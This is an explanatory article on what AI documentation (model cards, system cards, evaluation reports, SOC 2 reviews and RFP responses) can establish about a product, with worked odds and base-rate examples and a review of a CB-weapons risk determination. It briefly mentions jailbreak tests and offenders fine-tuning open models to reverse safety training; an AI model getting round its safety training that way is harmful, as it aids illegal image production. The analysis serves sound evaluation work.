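# What model cards, system cards, evaluation reports, security reviews and RFP responses can and cannot prove about an AI product

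## What are the five documents, and what does it take for one to prove something?

An organisation that buys an AI product can seldom look inside it. The developer keeps the training data and often the model itself, and the buyer usually has to decide before its staff have used the product for long. The buyer therefore relies on documents, of which five kinds are common: the model card, the system card, the evaluation report, the security review and the vendor's response to a request for proposals (RFP). Regulators, researchers and journalists read many of the same documents for similar reasons.

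Suppose an insurer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their claims, and the vendor sends all five documents. The insurer learns how the underlying model scored on public tests, which safeguards surround it, that an accounting firm found the vendor's access controls in order, and how quickly the vendor promises to report a breach. The insurer still cannot tell how often the assistant will give a customer the wrong deadline, because nobody has tested it on such questions with the insurer's own policies loaded. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) opens with a review team in nearly this position, which has a thick package from a supplier but cannot establish which model the supplier tested or whether the results apply to the version the team will install. More pages of the same kind would not help the insurer much. It needs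 to know what each document is about and how strong the evidence in it is.

### Model, system and organisation

A model is one identified version of a trained network, apart from any product that uses it. A system is the assembled product, which includes one or more models and their instructions, data sources, tools, filters, monitoring and human review. A configuration is the exact versions and settings of all those parts at a given time. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction between models and systems. It states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

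The boundary between a model and a system is less settled than this suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary ambiguous across them. They propose that a modern model consists of its architecture (the layout of the network) and its parameters (the numbers that training sets), and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system. Liability can depend on the difference. In one case they discuss, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

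One model can also be part of systems that behave very differently. In a June 2026 system card, the AI developer Anthropic described releasing a single new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. The claim "It refuses such requests" could therefore be true of one configuration and false of the other. A buyer also can't work out whether a system is safe just by checking whether each component is safe. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, pointed out that safe components may form an unsafe system, and that engineers can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components.

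The organisation is the company behind the product, including its staff, procedures and controls. A control is a routine that prevents or catches a failure, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. A company with excellent controls may still sell a mediocre model. Accountants use "system" to cover much of the organisation too, so the word has a wider meaning in an auditor's report than in a system card. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) counts people, procedures, data and physical premises as parts of the system that an auditor examines.

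Some claims concern none of these three. For example, "The vendor must delete our data when the contract ends" is about a contractual duty, and a buyer can check it by reading the contract.

### The five documents

A model card is a developer's structured description of a model, including its intended uses, test results and known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages in nine parts, including the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the test data, results for separate groups of people, and caveats. The people who trained the model write the card from their own records and tests, and some fill it in much more fully than others. They write it for anyone who might build on the model, policymakers, and people affected by its outputs.

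A system card is a developer's account of an AI system or a model release, usually covering safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. Developers use the term for both, but *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), applies it to an entire AI system, often several models working together on one task. The company that assembles the system or releases the model writes the card from its own design records and testing, sometimes with results from outsiders. *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, from AI Usage Cards, lists regulators, policymakers and informed users as the readers of system cards.

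An evaluation report records a particular test, with its question, the thing tested, the method, the results and their uncertainty. The thing tested may be a bare model, a model with some safeguards switched off, or a finished product. The author may be the developer, a contractor, a university group or a government institute. The report is based on the test's prompts, answers and scores, and it best suits a reader who has to decide whether one specific claim is true.

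A security review examines how an organisation or product protects data and systems. Examples are an ISO certificate, a penetration test (in which hired specialists try to break in) and a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. The examiner works from the company's description of itself and from tests of its controls. A comparison of such reports on the U.S. Department of Labor's website (2022) lists the readers as the company's management, its customers, business partners and other specified parties. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI-based contract management, has a SOC 2 report on controls relevant to security, availability and confidentiality. The accountants' criteria offer two other categories, processing integrity and privacy.

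An RFP response is a vendor's written reply to one buyer's request for proposals, including answers to any questionnaires the buyer attaches. The buyer sets the questions. For negotiated purchases by the US government, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.2* requires a competitive RFP to describe at least the requirement, the expected contract terms, the information a proposal must contain and the factors for judging it. The vendor's staff base their answers on product documentation, earlier proposals and what their managers are willing to commit to. The response describes what the vendor is offering to supply and on what terms.

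These formats have different origins. Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in January 2019. Arnold and colleagues had by then posted their FactSheets, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which suppliers in industries such as telecommunications use to give written assurance, based on their own tests, that a product meets a requirement. System cards followed in 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed them as an overview of a system's components and how these interact, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype for the ranking of Instagram's feed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which entered limited preview in April 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview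 update* (2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration. Security reviews and RFP responses come from much older traditions. American accountants created the SOC 2 report around 2011 because customers kept asking for reports under SAS 70, an earlier auditing standard, on risks it was never meant to cover. Governments and companies were inviting written proposals long before anyone sold AI.

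### Five kinds of statement

Most of these documents mix several kinds of statement. In a declaration, a party states its position on its own authority: "This model is not suitable for medical advice." A description explains how something is built or works: "The assistant searches the policy library and passes three extracts to the model." A measurement gives the result of a test: "The model answered 412 of 500 questions correctly." An attestation is an outside examiner's signed opinion that stated criteria were met within a stated scope: "In our opinion, the access controls operated effectively from January to December." A promise commits its maker to future conduct: "We will report any breach within 48 hours."

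Mitchell and colleagues include three of these on a single page in their sample card for a smile detector. They declare the model unsuitable for detecting emotion, describe it as a convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition), and report its error rates by age and gender with 95% confidence intervals. A SOC 2 report separates its parts more clearly. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains a description of the company's system, a written assertion by management about that description and the controls, and the accountant's own opinion.

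The kinds matter because they go wrong in different ways. A description is false if the engineers built the product differently. A measurement can be accurate but be of the wrong thing, and an attestation can be sound but not cover the part of the business the buyer cares about. A promise is neither true nor false when the vendor makes it. If the vendor breaks it, the buyer may have a legal remedy, but that isn't evidence that the product worked.

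The same sentence about encryption may be a binding promise or only a declaration, depending on the legal setting. In US federal purchasing, a response to an RFP is an offer that would bind the vendor if accepted, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *What is the difference between an offer and a proposal?*. An agency may instead send out a request for information to learn about the market before it intends to buy. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, responses to that request are not offers, so the agency cannot accept them to form a contract.

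### What "prove" means here

None of the five documents proves anything about a product in the way that a mathematician proves a theorem. To prove, in this setting, is to support to a degree. A standard way to express the degree is to ask how much more likely the document would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

support = P(document, if the claim is true) ÷ P(document, if the claim is false)

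Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is accurate enough, and that accurate assistants pass a certain test nine times in ten and inaccurate ones twice in ten. A report of a pass then has a ratio of 4.5, and the insurer should raise its confidence from 50% to about 82%. A line in the RFP response that reads "highly accurate" has a ratio close to 1, since vendors of good and bad assistants are about equally likely to write it. Real buyers can rarely put figures on these probabilities, but it is still right to ask of any page in the package whether the vendor would have sent it even if the claim were false.

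A genuine document is very strong evidence that its author made certain statements on a certain date. Lawyers treat the truth of those statements as a separate question. Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*) defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". A letter that a party offers only to show that the vendor wrote it is not hearsay. Similarly, a model card from March that lists a weakness is good evidence that the developer knew of it by March, but much poorer evidence that the developer listed every weakness it knew. Omissions are even harder to interpret because, as NTIA found, cards differ so much in content that it is difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

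### Five tests

A document doesn't lend much support to a claim about the product itself unless it largely passes five tests. Each test checks for a way the document could exist even if the claim were false.

The document must cover the same object and version as the claim. Mitchell and colleagues show why with a second sample card, for a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By version 5 the team had applied methods to reduce the bias, and performance was more even. The product name had not changed, but anyone who judged one version by the other's figures would have been badly misled. Arnold and colleagues propose that suppliers issue a new version of the FactSheet whenever they change the service.

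The document must also report an observation, not only an assertion. The two types of SOC 2 report show the difference. For a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, meaning that they would meet the criteria if they operated effectively. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and their results. Good design makes effective operation more likely, but the accountant doesn't test for effective operation in a Type 1 report.

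Someone other than the author must also be able to check the method. The AI Research Center argues that "82 percent accuracy" means little without the test set version, prompt wording, scoring rule, model settings, exclusions and date. Even long documents do not always allow this check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, since some depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot access. It found similar practices across the industry. The results may still be right, but readers have to take them on trust, so it matters a good deal who the author is.

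That author should be independent or have something to lose by being wrong. Arnold and colleagues warn that a supplier left to choose its own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". An outside examiner only reduces the problem. In a SOC 2 engagement, for example, the company's management decides which services and categories the report will cover. Having something to lose can partly substitute for independence. A vendor is not a neutral judge of its own uptime, but it has a reason to get the figure right if its RFP response commits it to pay for every hour of failure.

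Last, the conditions of the test should resemble the conditions of use. For a model meant for one workplace, Mitchell and colleagues suggest two sets of test data, one that matches the people who work there and another with harder cases, such as children and the elderly. They trained their own smile detector, a basic proof of concept, on photographs of celebrities and tested it on more of them, so their results don't show how it would do on a dim phone snapshot. For the insurer, this is probably the hardest requirement to satisfy. An independent laboratory could examine exactly the right version with a fully published method and still use tidy exam questions, when real customers send half a sentence and a blurred photo of a letter.

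How a document fares on these tests depends heavily on its object and its author, which differ as follows.

| Document | Object | Author | Main kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model in one version | The model's developer | Description |
| System card | An assembled system, or a model release | The company that builds or releases it | Description and declaration |
| Evaluation report | Whatever the testers tested | The developer or an outside tester | Measurement |
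| Security review | An organisation's controls or a product's defences | Usually an outside examiner | Attestation |
| RFP response | The vendor's offer and the duties it would take on | The vendor | Promise |

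## What does a model card establish about a model?

Model cards were created in response to failures discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues cite her case and complain that the documentation supplied with trained models, if any, gave users very little help in judging whether a model suited their purpose. Much of their design is meant to keep good average results from hiding bad results for particular people.

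### The design of the card

Mitchell and colleagues compare the card's list of unsuitable uses to the warning labels on food and toys. Besides the parts named in the previous section, the card has parts for training data, ethical risks and metrics, where the developer explains its choice of measures. Another part, called Factors, covers whatever might change the model's performance, such as the people in the data, the camera or the lighting.

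In the Factors section, the developer has to list the factors that could foreseeably affect the model's performance, list those it tested, and explain any difference. A reader can compare the two lists to see which factors the developer knew might matter but did not test.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a smaller group. Suppose a developer tests a face model on 900 photos of younger people and 100 of older people, and the model errs on 5% of the younger faces and 30% of the older ones. The overall error rate is 7.5%, a quarter of the rate for older people. Splitting results by one factor at a time may not be enough to reveal such gaps. Mitchell and colleagues retell the story of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries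 and many Black people in its factories, but they missed that the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model can also look fair by gender and by race yet fail one combination of the two, so model cards are meant to include "intersectional" results, which cover such combinations.

In the sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues report four error rates, both overall and by age and gender. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiles it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same for its "not smiling" labels. All four overall rates lie between 4% and 14%, but the results are less even across age and gender groups. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men, so many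 of the older men whom the model labels as smiling are not. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate. The researchers conclude that the detector would suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection, where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence, and that using it on a diverse audience may be unwise. They also list race, skin type, camera and lighting as relevant factors, but could not test them because no public dataset of smiles had the labels.

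### What follows from a card

A genuine model card is strong evidence of what its author declared about a named version of the model. For example, the smile detector's card warns against using it to track people's moods, so an employer who used it that way on staff would have little basis for claiming there was no warning. Admitted weaknesses also deserve more trust than advertised strengths, because a developer has little reason to invent a flaw.

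Test results deserve a level of trust between the two. They support a claim about how that version performed on that data, if the developer tested competently and reported honestly. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading presentation of results, deliberate or not, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Their caution seems justified, since *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got.

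Even an honestly written model card leaves much unknown. Its results are for the model alone, not for the insurer's assistant built on it. The developer can't list weaknesses it never looked for. It may also keep the training data private. Mitchell and colleagues allow this, and in that case ask only for basic details, such as how the data divides between groups.

A model card's statement of intended use does not bind anyone by itself. To bind users, a developer needs a licence or an acceptable use policy with legal force. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models, as of January 2026, on Hugging Face, the public repository where many developers share models and their cards. They found such a policy for only 106. About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use. A card may therefore discourage a use that the model's licence allows.

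### How complete real cards are

All this assumes that the developer has filled in the card properly. An early survey by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, published in 2024, covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. According to Chae and colleagues' summary of the literature, the survey found notable deficiencies in how cards described a model's limitations and evaluation. Someone building on the model needs these parts most.

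Later work suggests the pattern has lasted. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face cards and marked each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability (how far people can understand the model's inner workings). The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so even a diligent buyer would struggle to compare two cards.

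Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Software searched the web for material on each topic, three language models graded it, and the majority grade counted. The whole exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic received about 80% of the available points, while most providers received less than 60%. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on documentation of deceptive behaviour, which is worth four points per model.

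These scores measure completeness. A developer would score well if it published a detailed but false account of its safety tests, and badly if it ran excellent tests but kept them private. The method also depends on the search finding the right page and on language models grading it sensibly.

A section of a model card can also be filled in but contain too little information. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a score of zero for OpenAI's answer about how it acquires training data. The answer, which also appears in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, was that the data included "information that is publicly available on the internet", information from third-party partners, and material from users and human trainers. It lists broad sources but hardly any methods.

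For the same reason, it is risky to judge cards by counting words. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of their 500 popular models had a card of some kind and 376 had safety-specific fields. When they searched the cards for safety keywords, 256 matched the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But that category's keywords include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities would count. The number of cards that discuss such weapons is probably a good deal lower. They also found that downloads predict almost nothing about the depth of documentation. That finding is based on similar keyword counts, but better counting probably wouldn't reveal a strong link. Either way, buyers shouldn't assume that a popular model has a good card.

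The study closest to the question of proof is Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. The three-point scale runs from "unsubstantiated" to "well-supported" and is aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI. It measures how far a reader can verify a claim, not whether the claim is true. For example, a reader could start to check "The model refused 480 of these 500 published requests", but could not check "Our model is safe for children" if the card gave no evidence for it.

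| | Well-supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worst of the groups, although they are the claims for which buyers and regulators most need support. There are two reasons not to rely on the exact figures. First, about a quarter of the documents were HELM reports, so 38.1% is not a rate for model cards alone. Second, Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8%, which is about what 412 independent claims would produce. Claims from the same card are related, since a developer who documents one test carefully will probably do the same for the next, so the real uncertainty is likely wider. Even so, only a very large error would turn 38% into a comfortable majority.

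### Why a card does not pass to a model's descendants

Many models on Hugging Face are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and change. The card describes one set of parameters. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on new data. Distillation trains another network to imitate the original's outputs. Compression also changes the parameters, for example by storing each one with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, though the aim is usually to keep the behaviour nearly the same. Each of these methods produces a new model that the tests in the original card did not cover.

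Chae and colleagues build this into a template for a safety card. It limits the safety properties in the card to one release, requires anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model to update or replace the card, and calls for a new safety evaluation after distillation, merging with another model or retraining for alignment. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that users can easily reverse the safety training of open models, and that offenders fine-tune such models on their own computers to produce illegal images. The old results can lapse even when nobody intends harm. If the insurer's vendor fine-tunes an open model on ten years of claims letters and forwards the original card, its line about refusing 95% of harmful requests describes the model before the vendor changed it.

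Some of the original model's card is still useful for a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the architecture, and a weakness in the original is a good reason to look for the same weakness in the fine-tuned model. The original's refusal rates and other safety results are a much poorer guide to how the fine-tuned model will behave.

Through distillation, a model may have picked up its refusal style or biases from a commercial model whose outputs its developer used as training data. Chae and colleagues describe this problem as hidden heritage. Developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way, so a reader of the card can't tell where the behaviour came from or whether anyone tested it in the commercial model.

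### A card that helps its users decide

Platforms that look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mostly start with hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have already identified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use classifiers, which are models that estimate whether an image is abusive. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier with a model card. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

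Even a plain description of how a detection tool was built can help a platform guess which images it will miss. Some tools learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the combined kind can miss images where the child's face is not visible. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on restricted data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US reporting hotline.

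The card's most striking results are those broken down by racial group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in each other group. Mitchell co-wrote the article, and ROOST makes a moderation tool that supports the classifier, so neither is a neutral judge of how good the card is. But the figures are fairly credible because they come from OpenAI and are unflattering to it.

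A platform can use this information to choose its threshold, the classifier score above which it flags an image. A lower threshold catches more abuse but produces more false alarms. With figures for abuse caught and false alarms, a site with two trained reviewers can work out which threshold they can handle, and a hotline that sorts reported material can choose to miss less abuse and review more images. ROOST adds that the card reports weaker results for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A video platform therefore knows it has to run its own trial.

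Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also estimates that the classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be right, but this follows from the first estimate. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of its previous level, the share of correct flags rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. Three early partners also supplied figures, but these measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank the partners' experiences by them. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier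 caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

Outsiders will find this hard to check. Kale and colleagues point out that possessing the material is illegal in most countries, that even AI developers can use it only in narrow circumstances, and that no standard test set exists. The card is valuable partly because so few others could produce these numbers, but this also makes readers depend heavily on OpenAI.

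### Why a good test result can mean mostly false alarms

ROOST mentions that OpenAI's card explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can look very different on a test set and on real traffic. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common true cases are among the items that the classifier sees. The formula is

precision = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate (the share of true cases that the classifier flags), f is the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that it flags) and b is the base rate.

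Suppose a hypothetical classifier detects 95% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless items. If 1 item in 100 is a true case, precision is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49%. The table shows how the results for a million items change as true cases become rarer.

| True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
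| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A developer who tests it on a set that is half abuse images and half harmless ones can truthfully report a precision of 99%, while a platform where abuse is rare can find that more than 99 in 100 of the same classifier's flags are wrong. A flag is 95 times as likely for a true case as for a harmless item (0.95 ÷ 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 95, as in the previous section. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, they are still below 1 to 100 after a flag.

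The classifier is still useful. In the last row, reviewers who look only at flagged items will find a true case in about 1 of every 106 items, instead of 1 in 10,000. But because almost all of these flags are wrong, the platform must not ban users or report them to the police based on a flag alone. To make half the flags correct at that base rate, with the same detection rate, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless items to about 1 in 10,500.

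A model card can provide the detection and false alarm rates but not the base rate, which depends on who uses the platform and what they upload. The detection and false alarm rates may also differ from those on the card, for example if a site's harmless images include far more family beach photos than the developer's test set did. A short trial with human reviewers, like those of OpenAI's partners, is probably the best way to estimate all three rates for a given platform.

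### Missing documentation and missing safeguards

Surveys of model cards measure what developers document, and a developer that writes nothing about its safeguards may still have very good ones. Developers have several reasons to keep quiet. Rodriguez and colleagues name the fear of criticism or even liability as a major obstacle inside companies. Mamirov and colleagues add the cost of good documentation and the wish to protect trade secrets. In child safety, where offenders work together to get around safeguards, Kale and colleagues observe that developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of those safeguards.

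The less often developers publish the work they have done, the less a reader can infer when nothing is published. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a vendor has tested its model for bias, and that vendors who haven't tested never publish results. If half of those who test publish, the lack of published results should lower the insurer's estimate to 33%. If only one in twenty publishes, the estimate should fall only to 49%. No maker of a CSAM classifier had published a card before November 2026, so until then a buyer couldn't use the lack of one to judge which maker had the better tool.

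But the objection is only a defense against the charge that the developer has no safeguards. It gives the buyer no reason to believe the safeguards exist, so a buyer who needs that assurance still has to ask for the test results or run the tests. Otherwise, developers who publish their flaws will lose business to those who don't. A platform that rejects OpenAI's classifier because of the 61.3% figure and buys an undocumented one instead doesn't know whether the new tool will miss fewer Black children or more.

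## What does a system card add, and where does it stop?

A model card leaves out much of what the insurer is buying, such as the policy library, the filters and the people who take over difficult cases. A system card sometimes covers these parts, but developers use the name for two rather different documents.

### Two documents with one name

Meta and NTIA use "system card" to mean a description of an assembled product. Such a card for the insurer's assistant would show which documents the assistant searches, what checks its answers and when a human steps in.

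AI laboratories mostly use "system card" to mean a document they publish when they release a model, describing the safety tests they ran and their reasons for releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, for example, runs to more than 200 pages and covers weapons, hacking, harmful requests, honesty and the model's own welfare.

Some cards mix model and system documentation. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one product, in which a router sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. The GPT-5 card describes the router, but its tests centre on the two main models, each with its own scores. Good scores for both would not show how often the router picks the wrong model for a delicate question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) started as a release document on September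 3, and by the end of the month OpenAI had added an appendix about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model.

Google publishes a similar release document for its Gemini models and calls it a model card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) calls all such documents "model reports" to avoid confusion. Because a document's name doesn't show what the developer tested, a buyer has to look that up.

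### One safety claim, step by step

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, and in its September card it concludes that the model does not cross CB-2.

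| Step | What Anthropic did or found | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model must be able to replace a scarce specialist | Judged, as a matter of policy |
| Automated tests | Predict and design RNA sequences; predict which altered virus shells will assemble | Measured |
| Automated results | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people on the RNA task; better than a standard protein model on the shells | Measured |
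| Expert ratings | Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4 | Judgments recorded as numbers |
| Comparison with the threshold | Weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment keep the model below CB-2 | Judged |
| Safeguards | The same expanded limits on dual-use biology research as for Mythos 5 | Decided |
| Remaining risk | For known weapons, low but not negligible | Judged |
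| Release | Fable 5.1 for everyone, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users | Decided |

Mythos 5.1 passed the thresholds Anthropic had set for "notable capability" on both automated tests. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2 because it regards such tests as early indicators that are not sufficient by themselves. The decision is therefore based mostly on the judgment of experts who had worked with the model.

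Those opinions are hard to summarise. Of three chemistry experts, two found the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a zero. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that generalists largely closed the gap in this scenario, but stresses that the specialists kept a modest edge because they caught technical details the model missed. A pessimist could take the same results as a sign that the model already replaces some expertise.

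The card is also inconsistent about which version was tested. In its summary of these risks, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section ran on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it reports that the people in the expert exercises generally used an earlier version, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this earlier version had somewhat worse judgment than the final one. If so, the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold may be smaller in the released model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version too, but acknowledges that the difference between versions modestly lowers its confidence.

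Outsiders who examined the public evidence mostly accept the conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the finding depends too much on so few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade of the model on November 9. In one test for the new card, graders estimated that a team would have needed 15 working days to reproduce its work without the model, up from 8.4 days with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the upgraded model is also below CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold, which readers can't learn from the card.

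A numerical threshold still requires judgment. One criterion in Anthropic's test for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Shortly before the 5.2 release, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Because the estimate is so close to 2 and the range is so wide, the result depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Outsiders can't settle the question from the September card, because Anthropic removed many of its own measures of research speed from the public version of the risk report that the card relies on.

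### From a score to "safe enough"

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026), an Oxford position paper, is mainly about the step from a result to a conclusion. It distinguishes descriptive claims, which report a result, from normative claims, which assert that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or adequately protected. Getting from a descriptive claim such as "The model scored 99.53%" to a normative one such as "The model is ready for release" requires further premises, whatever the score.

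Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and 99.53% of the replies on its own website, claude.ai, did not help with the harm. If people sent the site a million such requests in a month, 4,700 replies would fail at the same rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the replies contain. Anthropic also tested the model without the website's instructions, and many of the failures it found there were mild. For example, the model declined to give a drug dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. If the same 4,700 replies contained working instructions for a nerve agent, nobody would call the model safe. A test can't settle how much harm is tolerable, so someone has to decide that too.

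Vishwarupe and colleagues list five types of safety claim and what a reader would need in order to check them.

| Type of claim | Example | Needed to check it | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, grading rules and model version | The prompts and the graders' instructions |
| Effect of safety training | Training cut toxic output by 80% | The original model, the training settings and the model that scored its answers | The scoring model and the test software |
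| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous help above the threshold | The test procedure, and the threshold with its rationale | Both |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its safety training) | The jailbreaks, grading rules and model version | The jailbreaks and the grading rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method and the testers' qualifications | A clear method and independent access |

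They call the pattern an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim matters more. They argue that AI safety reverses this, so a modest claim about image recognition may come with code and a fixed test set, while a claim that could decide a release may come with a paragraph of prose. They rate the reproducibility of each kind of claim broadly and partly by their own judgment, but readers can easily check any card for the items the table lists as missing.

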